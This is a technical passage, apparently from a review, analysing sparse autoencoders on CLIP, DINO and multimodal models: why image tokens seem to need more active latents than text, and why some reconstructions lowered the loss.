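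A fair comparison would also need explained variance to be computed the same way for vision and language models. Suppose an image has 50 tokens, one of which has an unusually long vector, as happens in CLIP. The long token's squared distance from the mean is 51, and each of the other 49 tokens' is 1, for a total of 100. If an SAE reconstructs the long token perfectly and captures half the variation in each of the others, its total squared error is 24.5, so it explains 75.5% of the variance. Averaging the 50 tokens' separate scores instead would give 51%.

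Low explained variance can also mean that the activations vary little. The CLS-only ReLU SAE at layer 0 explains 82% of the variance, although the average cosine similarity between its reconstructions and the original activations is 0.98. This is probably because the CLS token is nearly the same for every image at that depth, so even small errors are large compared with the differences between images.

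Loss recovered has the advantage of reflecting what the model uses. But CLIP and GPT-2 perform different tasks, and zero ablation affects them differently, so the same percentage doesn't mean they have lost the same amount of ability.

**The type of SAE** also matters, as the TopK and ReLU SAEs on the CLS token showed. The difference extends beyond that token. At layer 10, the all-token TopK SAE explains 82% of the variance with 64 active latents, while the spatial-only ReLU SAE explains 72% with 89.

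**Dictionary width** has a smaller effect on reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 20 active latents on vectors that summarise whole images in CLIP ViT-L, varying the width from 1 to 64 times the number of dimensions. Increasing the width raised the explained variance from 70% to 79% for the model's final output, but made almost no difference at layer 11.

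Width also affects what the latents represent. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents from SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes that people had labelled in images, such as a striped belly. They then tested whether the matched latents changed as expected between pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute. Wider dictionaries gave better matches but tended to do worse on the paired images, and the authors recommend a moderate width.

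The amount of training data also differs. One pass through ImageNet gives an all-token SAE about 64 million tokens and a CLS-only SAE about 1.3 million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE in their main language-model experiments on 500 million tokens.

### Which number of active latents is right

Even if all of these were matched, the chosen L0 might not be a good one. Joseph and colleagues suggested a larger k for vision because some latents in their TopK SAEs had several unrelated meanings. They don't report how common such latents are at each k, so this observation alone isn't enough to conclude that a larger k would help.

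Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial activations made from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features present on average. With 11 active latents, the SAE learned the true features. With 5, every latent mixed several features. With 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

SAEs with few active latents mix features because this reduces the squared error. If dogs often appear on grass and the SAE can't activate a latent for each, a dog latent that includes some grass gives a better reconstruction on average. SAEs also mix features that rarely occur together, by subtracting one from the other. In the experiment with 5 active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features.

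Poor training isn't the cause. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it 1.8 active latents on average instead of the true 2, and training moved it away from the correct features. SAEs also recover more easily from too many active latents than from too few. An SAE that started with 20 and came down to 11 learned the true features, but one that started with 2 and went up to 11 ended with many wrong ones.

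These results weaken the case for comparing SAEs at equal explained variance, because when too few latents are active, the SAE with the better reconstruction can have worse features.

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' directions overlap. Mixed latents share components, so more mixing should mean more overlap. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. An L0 of around 200 also gave the best results when a simple classifier used a handful of latents to predict labels. They conclude that most public language SAEs have too few active latents, many of them fewer than 100.

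If they are right, the comparison uses too low a count of active latents for language models. The steering paper's 300 to 700 active latents for CLIP would be 1.5 to 3.5 times the language-model count of 200, instead of the 6 to 35 times implied by the paper's GPT-2 figures. The Prisma paper's all-token counts would be 3.6 to 10 times the language-model count.

The figure of 200 is approximate. In one of the Gemma experiments the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0, so the paper presents its measure as better at ruling out counts that are too low than at finding the best one. There may not be a single best count. With 750 active latents on Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. A result from two language models also doesn't give the right number for CLIP. It makes it plausible that SAEs mix features at k = 64, but SAEs with over a thousand active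 latents may also mix features, because they have too many.

Pach and colleagues found the opposite pattern in vision, with clearer latents when fewer are active. They score a latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. Let $a_n$ be the latent's activation on image $n$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

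$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs of images. Under that formula, a latent that is active on few images could never score close to 1, yet some of theirs do. In a test with 1,000 pairs of latents, the latent whose images people judged more alike also had the higher score 79% of the time.

They trained SAEs on the final output of CLIP ViT-L with four values of k:

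| k | Explained variance | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The model's own neurons scored 0.01. Pach and colleagues chose k = 20 as a compromise between clear latents and good reconstruction.

The score is biased toward narrow latents. With k = 1, the SAE sorts images into groups, and the images in a group are bound to resemble one another. A latent for stripes could have one clear meaning and still score poorly, because a zebra and a deckchair look different overall. The SAEs in this test also reconstructed one summary vector per image, so the results don't contradict the suggestion that spatial tokens need a larger k.

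Chiaburu and colleagues did test spatial tokens, and measured interpretability in two ways. The first was the similarity score of Pach and colleagues. For the second, they gave a language model captions of image patches and a latent's activations on those patches, and had it describe what the latent responded to. The model then used its description to predict the latent's activations on other images, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

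The two measures ranked the SAEs differently. On the similarity score, the ReLU SAEs with half their latents active came first and the matching-pursuit SAEs last, for every model and dataset. On the prediction score, the matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest average, 0.35, against 0.26 for the ReLU SAEs and 0.08 for the TopK SAEs. The prediction score has only modest support from human judgement. Its correlation with people's scores over 14 images was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

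Because the type of SAE changed along with the share of active latents, these results can't isolate the effect of the number of active latents. A direct test of the Prisma suggestion would use one type of SAE on CLIP's spatial tokens and vary only k, from below 64 to several hundred. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their overlap measure for fields without labelled benchmarks. It needs no captions or human ratings, so it could be applied to those SAEs.

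## Why image tokens might need more latents

Training choices account for some of the gap between CLIP and GPT-2, but in the Prisma paper Joseph and colleagues also suggest four possible causes in the images and the models. Images may be denser in information than text, CLIP may divide an image into too few tokens, the CLS token and the spatial tokens may have different functions, and training methods borrowed from language models may suit vision models poorly. The paper's evidence for these conjectures consists of rough calculations and a count of the latents in use at each layer.

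### Denser images

Joseph and colleagues suggest that visual input is inherently denser than language and lacks its power-law distribution. In text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Under Zipf's law, a power law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one.

The difference in density is clearest at the model's input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and it first represents each token by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. An SAE with a latent for every token and every position could reconstruct that sum exactly with two active latents. CLIP has no vocabulary of patches. It compresses the 3,072 colour values in a 32-pixel patch (32 × 32 × 3) into 768 numbers that can vary continuously. This contrast applies only before the first layer. Attention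 then adds information from earlier tokens, so GPT-2's later vectors also describe context, yet the SAEs on those layers have few active latents too.

Power laws affect L0 through the frequencies of the latents. If an SAE has $N$ latents and latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of the tokens, then

$$\text{L0} = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N.$$

Suppose the most common of 49,152 latents is active on every token and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, $p_i = 1/i$. L0, the sum of the frequencies, is then about 11. If the frequencies fall with the square root of the rank instead, $p_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$, L0 is about 440. Both are power laws, so L0 depends on how steeply the frequencies fall and not just on whether they follow a power law.

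SAEs trained on vision-language models also use their latents very unevenly. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on image and text embeddings from CLIP and three similar models. Just 512 latents had 99% of the total energy, where a latent's energy is its average value over the dataset. This is only weak evidence against the power-law explanation, because each embedding summarises a whole image or text and the 99% figure covers both.

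Language models also have some common latents. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes the SAE latents of text-search models as "Zipfian vocabularies", but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines language-model latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. L0, the average number of active latents per token, limits how many such latents an SAE can have. An SAE with an L0 of 20 can have fewer than 200, while one with an L0 of 1,000 can have nearly 10,000. Ranking the latents for CLIP and GPT-2 by how often they are active would show whether CLIP's extra active latents are a few thousand very common ones or come from the whole dictionary.

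There is better evidence that a patch's content affects how many latents are active. The BatchTopK SAE in *PEAK* (2026) reconstructs an image generator's activations with an average of 32 active latents at each of 256 positions, or 8,192 per image. It used more latents on detailed patches and near the centre, and fewer on backgrounds. The corners also had many active latents, although they seldom contain the main subject, so content may not be the only influence.

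*SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked the patches of ImageNet pictures by their number of active latents and kept only the top quarter. Classification accuracy stayed close to 70%, well above the accuracy with a random quarter. In one picture of a dog, the remaining patches showed almost nothing but the dog. Both results compare patches with other patches, so they don't show that patches need more latents than words.

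A direct test would compare the intrinsic dimension of activations in vision and language models, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary around a given point. *SoftSAE* (2026) is based on the idea that this number differs between inputs, so complex inputs need more latents than simple ones. CLIP ViT-B/32 and GPT-2 small would be convenient to compare because both have vectors of 768 numbers, but the Prisma paper doesn't estimate the intrinsic dimension for either.

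### Fewer tokens per image

CLIP ViT-B/32 has about 50 tokens per image, and GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at a time, about 20 times as many. Joseph and colleagues divide CLIP's 500 active latents per patch by 20 and get 25, which is within GPT-2's range of 12 to 74. The same calculation with the averages from their tables gives about 42 for the spatial-only SAEs and 76 for the all-token SAEs.

This division isn't justified, because L0 is already an average per token. The ratio of sequence lengths would matter if we were comparing totals. An image with 50 tokens and 500 active latents per token has 25,000 in total, while a full GPT-2 input has between about 12,000 and 76,000. These totals are similar, but there is no reason to treat one photograph and roughly 750 words as equal amounts of content.

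The result also depends on the longest text the language model can process, which doesn't directly affect how many latents a word needs. For a model that can process 100,000 tokens, the ratio would be 2,000 and CLIP's count would fall to a quarter of a latent per patch.

The calculation makes more sense as a prediction about smaller patches. If CLIP cut the same image into 1,024 patches and the total stayed at 25,000, each patch would have about 25 active latents. Whether the total would stay the same depends on the picture. Cutting a patch that shows four different objects into quarters could leave each quarter with a quarter of the latents, but if the patch shows only sky, each quarter needs the same latents as the whole. Attention also spreads information between patches, so in later layers a small patch may carry as much context as a large one.

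Another figure in the Prisma paper is slight evidence against the prediction. Joseph and colleagues repeat their earlier mistake when they scale the doubtful Kandinsky count from 479 active latents per patch down to 120. But if the total behind the 479 is real, each 14-pixel patch has almost the same number of active latents as a patch in CLIP ViT-B/32, with about a fifth of the area. A constant total of 25,000 would have given about 98 per patch. The two encoders and their SAEs differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint.

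Comparing two versions of CLIP would be a better test. CLIP ViT-B/16 has vectors of the same length as ViT-B/32, but its patches are 16 pixels wide instead of 32, so an image has 196 of them instead of 49. Researchers could train the same type of SAE on both models and compare them at equal explained variance. If patch size explains the gap, ViT-B/16 should use about a quarter as many active latents per patch as ViT-B/32, and an equal number would rule that explanation out.

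The two models could still differ for other reasons. A second experiment would avoid this by using one model and one SAE. It would show CLIP each high-resolution photograph whole, then each of its quarters, all scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. A patch from a quarter would cover a quarter as much of the scene as a patch from the whole photograph, and only the content of the patches would change.

### Different work for different tokens

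Joseph and colleagues also propose that the best k depends on the layer and on whether the token is the CLS token or a spatial token. Their evidence is the share of latents that are alive, meaning they activate on at least some input. The table shows this share for their SAEs on CLIP's residual stream.

| Layer | CLS token only, ReLU | CLS token only, TopK (k = 64) | Spatial tokens only, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
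| 0 | 4.3% | 46.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 5.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 21.9% | 100% |
| 6 | 29.5% | 28.8% | 100% |
| 7 | 51.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 82.1% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| 9 | 93.7% | 98.9% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 94.6% | 100% |
| 11 | 100% | 98.0% | 55.7% |

Joseph and colleagues see a rise for the CLS token and a decline for the spatial tokens, and attribute both to information moving from the spatial tokens to the CLS token. The rise is clear and, apart from layer 0, appears in both types of SAE. The decline is much less certain. Values are lower at layers 8, 9 and 11, but return to 100% at layer 10, where the SAE had a much stronger penalty. The lowest value is at layer 1, long before any decline could have begun. In the all-token SAEs, which also reconstruct the spatial tokens, at least 99.99% of the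 latents are alive at every layer.

The share of alive latents reflects variety across images, whereas L0 is the number of latents active on one token. An SAE with a latent for each of 1,000 dog breeds could have all 1,000 alive but only one active per image. In the CLS-only ReLU SAEs, L0 falls from 935 at layer 0 to 386 at layer 11, while the share of alive latents rises.

The alive latents therefore don't support the conclusion that the CLS token needs a larger k in later layers. The TopK SAEs offer some support for it, because 64 active latents explain 96% of the variance at layers 1 and 2 but only 84% at layer 11.

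The CLS token is one of 50 tokens, so even a very high count of active latents on it couldn't explain much of the gap with language. At layer 11, its 1,189 active latents contribute only about 24 to the all-token average of 1,405.

A few spatial tokens may play a similar role to the CLS token, because some vision transformers store information about the whole image in a handful of patches. These are often patches of plain background, and their vectors become unusually long. Length alone can increase the number of active latents in a ReLU SAE. Suppose a latent has an offset of −1, and the dot product of its encoder direction with a token's vector is 0.3. The sum is −0.7, so the latent stays at zero. A vector ten times as long in the same direction gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the latent becomes active.

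*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes an intervention that could measure this effect. The researchers find the MLP neurons in DINOv2 that are most active on patches whose vectors are more than ten times the median length. They redirect two or 50 of these neurons to a register, an extra token that belongs to no patch. They also use a version of DINOv2 that had four registers from the start. Their SAEs have 32 active latents on average by design, so these experiments can't show a change in the average. Repeating them with ReLU SAEs would show how many active latents disappear along with the long vectors.

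### Training methods from language models

In the Prisma paper (April 2025), Joseph and colleagues wrote that training techniques specific to vision might give sparser SAEs but didn't exist yet. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) has since introduced one that relies on neighbouring patches often showing the same thing.

Their method groups an image's patches into regions according to how strongly the patches attend to one another and how close together they are. It then adds two penalties to the training loss, both based on which latents are active where:

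- The exclusive penalty discourages a latent from being active in several regions. It adds up the latent's activity over the regions and squares the sum. A latent that is active on one patch in each of two regions costs (1 + 1)² = 4, while two latents with one region each cost 1 + 1 = 2.
- The group penalty encourages the patches of a region to share latents. For each latent, it takes the square root of the number of patches in the region on which the latent is active. One latent that covers all four patches of a region costs 2, while four latents with one patch each cost 4.

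Liao and colleagues tested the method at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. An ordinary TopK SAE had 256 active latents per token, and theirs had 180 to 215. Both explained more than 99% of the variance. Their SAE's latents also matched regions of the image better, with an average overlap of 0.594 at layer 15, compared with 0.516 for the TopK SAE.

The average saving of about 61 latents is 24%, which is small compared with the gap between CLIP and language models. The saving may also have little to do with the new penalties. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 200 might explain more than 99% of the variance too, in which case the original 256 latents were more than necessary.

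Other recent methods let the number of active latents vary between inputs. *SoftSAE* learns how many latents to keep for each input. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax, which computes a threshold for each input and zeroes everything below it, so the researcher doesn't choose a k. These methods are meant to match the count to the input's complexity, which needn't lower the average. The SAE in *PEAK* varies its count from patch to patch and still averages 32 active latents.

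The matching-pursuit SAEs described earlier reduced the count far more, to less than 1% of latents on DINOv2's spatial tokens. But matching pursuit isn't specific to vision, so it might reduce the count just as much for language models, which would leave the gap in place. Confirming this explanation would require a method that reduces the count by a larger factor for image tokens than for text tokens, at the same explained variance.

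### Image and text tokens in one model

Multimodal language models allow a better-controlled comparison than comparing CLIP with GPT-2, because they process image and text tokens with the same weights. In a common design, an image encoder such as CLIP turns patches of an image into vectors, and a small network called an adapter converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside text tokens.

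In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP ViT-L/14 to Google's Gemma 2 2B with a linear adapter and trained only the adapter. Because the language model didn't change, they could use Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs already trained on its text activations, for both image and text tokens. They measured the share of latents active at each layer across 5,000 examples. In the early layers, image tokens had more active latents than text tokens, and the SAEs reconstructed the image tokens less accurately. Both differences largely disappeared around layer 18 of 26.

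The early difference doesn't establish that images need more latents. These SAEs had learned only from text, and the larger errors suggest that the image vectors were unfamiliar to them. Unfamiliar input can raise the count enormously. Lou and colleagues trained some SAEs on text and others on a mixture of images and text, and measured the average number of active latents on three multimodal models:

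| Model | SAE trained on text | SAE trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

They attribute the figure of 24,757.6 to image tokens that the SAE had never met in training.

The adapter also affects how many latents are active on image tokens. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same convergence in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the image tokens had many active latents at every layer. They trained new adapters with an extra term in the loss, the text SAE's error in reconstructing the image tokens. With these adapters, the image tokens in all three models had about as few active latents as text from the first layer on, and the SAEs reconstructed them about as well.

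This is the best evidence that a language model can receive usable visual information in a form that needs no more latents per token than text. Gemma 2 2B generally did slightly worse on standard tests of image understanding, while Llama improved on most of them. But the new adapters may have discarded visual detail that these tests don't measure, so the result doesn't show that a short list of latents can describe everything in CLIP's or DINOv2's own activations.

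Gemma's image tokens reach text-like counts in later layers, when the model may have finished using them, so the convergence may also have less to do with images than it seems. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set all of LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference, because the information had already passed to the text tokens. The same explanation applies to Gemma only if it also passes image information to its text tokens before the counts converge.

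Mixed SAEs, trained on both text and image tokens, avoid the problem of unfamiliar input, but their results conflict. On LLaVA-NeXT, Lou and colleagues' mixed SAE has about twice as many active latents as the text-trained one, and they suggest that image tokens cause the increase. On Chameleon and Anole, the mixed SAEs have only about 50 active latents. One possible reason is that Chameleon and its variant Anole turn images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas LLaVA-NeXT receives continuous vectors. That would fit the idea that a visual vocabulary makes it possible to represent images with few active latents, but the three models differ in too many other ways to establish it.

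Training settings could also explain a large difference in the number of active latents. Rajaram and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on a mixture of image and text tokens from a 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT. Their SAEs had an average of 5 active latents, while Lou and colleagues' had 192.5. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced only the image tokens with the SAEs' reconstructions, accuracy on questions about images fell slightly. When they replaced the text tokens too, it fell almost to the level of guessing. They attribute the larger drop to the difference between the captions in the training data and the test questions.

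Liao and colleagues counted the latents in a shared SAE that had an interpretable meaning only for images or only for text. In their ordinary TopK SAE, 18% to 27% of the interpretable latents were specific to images and 5% to 7% to text. Image tokens may therefore activate a more varied set of latents, but not necessarily more latents per token. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) also compares images with text, but its TopK SAEs allow the same number of active latents for both.

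None of these studies gives the average number of active latents per image token beside the number per text token. Venhoff et al. and Kravets et al. come closest, plotting the two shares at each layer. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses separate SAEs for the image tokens and text tokens of one model, which is a promising design. The text SAEs left the least variance unexplained, but both sets started from an SAE trained on a language model, which gave text an advantage.

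A fairer experiment would be to train one SAE from random weights on equal numbers of image and text tokens, with all vectors scaled to the same length and no fixed number of active latents per token. Researchers could then compare the number of active latents per image token and per text token at equal explained variance, in the early and middle layers where the model still uses the image tokens.

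## Where a reconstruction lowered the loss

In 2024, Fry lowered CLIP ViT-L's loss by replacing activations with the reconstruction from the SAE that averaged 26 active latents on the CLS token. An imperfect copy of a model's activations would normally be expected to raise the loss. Fry put each ImageNet label into the sentence "A photo of a {label}.", passed batches of images and their sentences through CLIP, and computed the contrastive loss, which CLIP was trained to minimise. The loss was 1.895 for the unmodified model and 1.775 with the SAE's reconstruction in place.

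Replacing CLIP's activation with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the loss from 1.895 to 1.775, or about 6%. This corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the correct match between image and sentence, from about 15% to about 17%. The SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained, so CLIP did better on this measure with part of its activation missing. The loss with the reconstruction dropped below the original within the first 40,000 training tokens. Each token is one image, so the SAE had seen about 3% of ImageNet by then. Fry called the cause unclear and asked for further investigation.

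### The CLS token in CLIP ViT-B/32

In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect in CLIP ViT-B/32. Their TopK SAEs on the CLS token, with 64 active latents, pass 100% loss recovered at layer 7 and reach 102.97% at layer 11, where the loss falls from 6.7622 to 6.7578.

The percentage is easier to interpret after rearranging the formula for loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 + \frac{\text{original loss} - \text{spliced loss}}{\text{zero-ablation loss} - \text{original loss}}.$$

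The reconstruction lowers the loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578, a fall of 0.0044. The score of 102.97% means that this fall is 2.97% of the rise in loss caused by zeroing the whole residual stream at layer 11. That rise is therefore about 0.148 (0.0044 / 0.0297), which brings the loss only to about 6.910, almost exactly that of a model guessing at random among 1,000 classes (6.908). With the reconstruction, the typical probability of the correct answer rises from 0.1157% to 0.1162%.

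The model card for this SAE, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, gives an explained variance of 84.2%, close to that of Fry's SAE. It also lists about 110 million training images, which would be 86 passes through ImageNet. The Prisma paper describes a single pass, so either this SAE trained far longer than the paper implies or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

Two other SAEs in the Prisma tables also reconstruct the CLS token at layer 11. No attention block follows this layer, and CLIP computes its image embedding from the CLS token alone, so the spatial tokens can no longer affect the loss. Zero ablation should therefore raise the loss by the same amount for all three SAEs. The table uses that increase, 0.148, to convert the ReLU SAEs' percentages into changes in loss.

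| SAE at layer 11 | Latents active on the CLS token | Loss recovered | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, CLS token only | 64 | 102.97% | −0.0044 |
| ReLU, all tokens | 1,189 | 98.03% | about +0.003 |
| ReLU, CLS token only | 386 | 84.19% | about +0.023 |

The worst of the three SAEs raises the loss by about five times as much as the best one lowers it, so whether the loss falls at this layer depends on the SAE. Lowering the loss doesn't require the TopK design, because Fry's SAE did it with ReLU. If the CLS-only ReLU SAE really had one pass through ImageNet and the TopK SAE had 86, training length could also explain some of the difference between them.

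The all-token ReLU SAEs recover more than 100% of the loss at layers 7 to 10 of the residual stream, but 98.03% at layer 11. The 100.8% at layer 10 corresponds to a fall in loss of about 0.001.

### The score of 135.77%

An SAE on the output of the MLP block at layer 11 has the highest score in the Prisma tables, 135.77%, but it lowered the loss only about half as much as the SAE that scored 102.97%.

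The difference comes from zero ablation. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, whereas zeroing one MLP block's output removes only what that block adds. At layer 11, zeroing the MLP output raises CLIP's loss by only about 0.006. The score is 35.77 points above 100%, so the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.3577 × 0.006, or about 0.002. On the residual stream, where zero ablation raises the loss by 0.148, the same reduction would have given a score of about 101.5%.

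A small denominator also magnifies errors. A change of 0.0001 in the measured loss moves the score by less than a tenth of a point on the residual stream, but by nearly two points on this MLP output. The 135.77% does show that CLIP barely depends on this block's output for the task, since deleting it raises the loss so little.

### DINO

The DINO SAEs reconstruct all tokens of the residual stream. Their reconstructions lower the loss slightly at layers 4 to 7 and at layer 10, and raise it at layers 8, 9 and 11. The largest drop is at layer 7, where the loss falls by about 0.8%, from 1.8854 to 1.8694.

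Reconstructions don't help more at later layers in DINO or in CLIP's all-token SAEs, although CLIP's CLS-only TopK SAEs score best at the last layer. The number of active latents doesn't distinguish DINO's good layers from its bad ones, since the SAEs at layers 7, 9 and 11 all average about 1,100.

### SAEs and transcoders that gave no gain

The spatial-only SAEs on CLIP did not lower the loss. Most of them explain 99% of the variance, so they leave the model nearly unchanged. The exception, at layer 10, is less accurate and raised the loss slightly. In CLIP's residual stream, only SAEs that reconstruct the CLS token lowered the loss, and many of those did not.

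Joseph and colleagues' transcoders also did not lower the loss. Reproducing an activation is harder for a transcoder than for an SAE, because the transcoder isn't given that activation as input.

In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues also found no reduction in loss when they spliced in TopK SAEs trained on all of CLIP's tokens, with 64 active latents. From layer 1 to layer 11, the spliced loss was 6.762, the same as the original, and the loss recovered was 100.0%. A drop as large as the one with the Prisma paper's CLS-only SAE at layer 11 would have lowered the loss to 6.758.

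The agreement is surprisingly exact. If zeroing a layer raises the loss by about 0.15 here too, a score of 100.0% means the loss changed by less than 0.0001. Yet these SAEs explain only 68% to 83% of the variance, and the spatial-only SAE at layer 10, which explains 72%, changed the loss by 0.0017. These particular errors may affect CLIP's loss unusually little, or the evaluation may not have passed the reconstructions on to the rest of the model. Rerunning the evaluation with the released SAEs would show which explanation is right.

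### Size of the effect and noise

The original loss doesn't involve the SAE, so it should be the same in every row of a model's table. In the Prisma tables it varies by about 0.0001 for CLIP and 0.0005 for DINO, perhaps because the researchers evaluated different rows on different batches of images. This variation is a rough estimate of the measurement noise.

| Case | Fall in loss | Drift of the original loss | Ratio |
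|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CLS-only TopK, layer 11 | 0.0044 | 0.0001 | 44 |
| CLIP, MLP output, layer 11 | about 0.002 | 0.0001 | about 20 |
| CLIP, all-token ReLU, layer 10 | about 0.001 | 0.0001 | about 10 |
| DINO, all-token ReLU, layer 7 | 0.0160 | 0.0005 | 32 |

All four falls in loss are much larger than the drift, so they are unlikely to come from rounding or the choice of batch. DINO's falls at other layers are smaller, and the closer they are to 0.0005, the less certain they are.

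But the drift can't replace an error bar. It reflects how the average loss moves between evaluations, while an error bar depends on how much the change in loss varies from image to image. If that change had a standard deviation of 0.1 across 10,000 test images, the standard error would be 0.1 / √10,000 = 0.001. A fall of 0.0044 would then be convincing, but a fall of 0.001 would be indistinguishable from zero. If every image changed by nearly the same amount, even the smaller fall would be reliable. Joseph and colleagues don't report how much the change varies between images.

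The drift also leaves out differences between training runs. Two SAEs with the same settings but different random starting weights can learn different latents and make different errors. The tables have one SAE for each setting, and the model card for the best CLIP case lists a single random seed, 42. Fry's result also comes from one main SAE. The loss fell by 0.12 in his test, much more than in any case in the Prisma tables, but he gave no error bar, and the two losses are on different scales.

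The Prisma paper does not report how classification accuracy changed. The loss can fall even if the model classifies no additional images correctly, because it may assign slightly higher probability to the correct class for images it already gets right.

### Later tests of accuracy

Later researchers did measure accuracy, and plain reconstructions usually lowered it. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on CLIP's CLS token, using unlabelled images from the dataset they would test on. They then replaced CLIP's activations with the reconstructions, either at the final layer or at all layers. They tested on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), CUB-200 (200 kinds of bird) and Tiny-ImageNet (shrunken ImageNet pictures in 200 classes). The table gives the percentage of images CLIP classified correctly without further training.

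| Dataset and model | Original CLIP | Reconstruction at the final layer | Reconstruction at all layers | Amplified reconstruction at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.07 | 58.22 | 58.01 | 62.69 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 63.96 | 63.42 | 64.05 | 66.81 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/32 | 51.76 | 48.08 | 47.45 | 49.41 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/16 | 55.06 | 51.43 | 51.81 | 53.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 56.64 | 36.33 | 30.56 | 39.49 |
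| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 61.08 | 54.84 | 52.96 | 58.81 |

Eleven of the twelve unamplified reconstructions lowered accuracy. The other raised it by 0.09 points, or nine more correct answers on CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images. The largest drops, of 20 and 26 points, came on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32. Tiny-ImageNet's pictures come from the same collection that Fry and the Prisma researchers used, but it is a much smaller training set than ImageNet-1k and its pictures have far less detail, so these SAEs may have been worse.

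In the last column, the researchers multiplied the active latents by a constant greater than one before decoding them. This raised accuracy above the original on CIFAR-100 but not on the other datasets. Their own method raised it in all six cases, by 0.93 to 4.12 points, but it keeps the original activation $x$. If $c$ is the list of latents, $D$ the decoder and $\gamma > 1$ the amplification, the method adds a multiple of

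$$D(\gamma c) - D(c)$$

to $x$ and rescales the result to the original length. These gains therefore come from strengthening what the SAE found, with the rest of the activation still in place. Chatzoudis and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as a source of harm, and propose switching the method off for images that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found more favourable evidence with a different kind of replacement. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, they tested transcoders that predict each MLP block's output from sparse latents at that layer and all earlier ones. They trained the transcoders on CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, using CIFAR-100, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One design kept the 128 largest positive latents at each layer.

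They then replaced the MLP blocks over a range of layers, so that errors at one layer carried over to the next. Replacing the blocks in later layers, or for the CLS token at all layers, preserved CLIP's accuracy and in some cases improved it. The predictions were imperfect, explaining between 85% and 95% of the variance when averaged over layers, depending on the model, dataset and design.

The Prisma transcoders gave no such gain, but they could use only the input to the block they replaced. Access to earlier layers may have helped the other team, and so may training on the dataset used for the test. The two teams also measured different things, accuracy and loss, and accuracy can improve without a lower loss.

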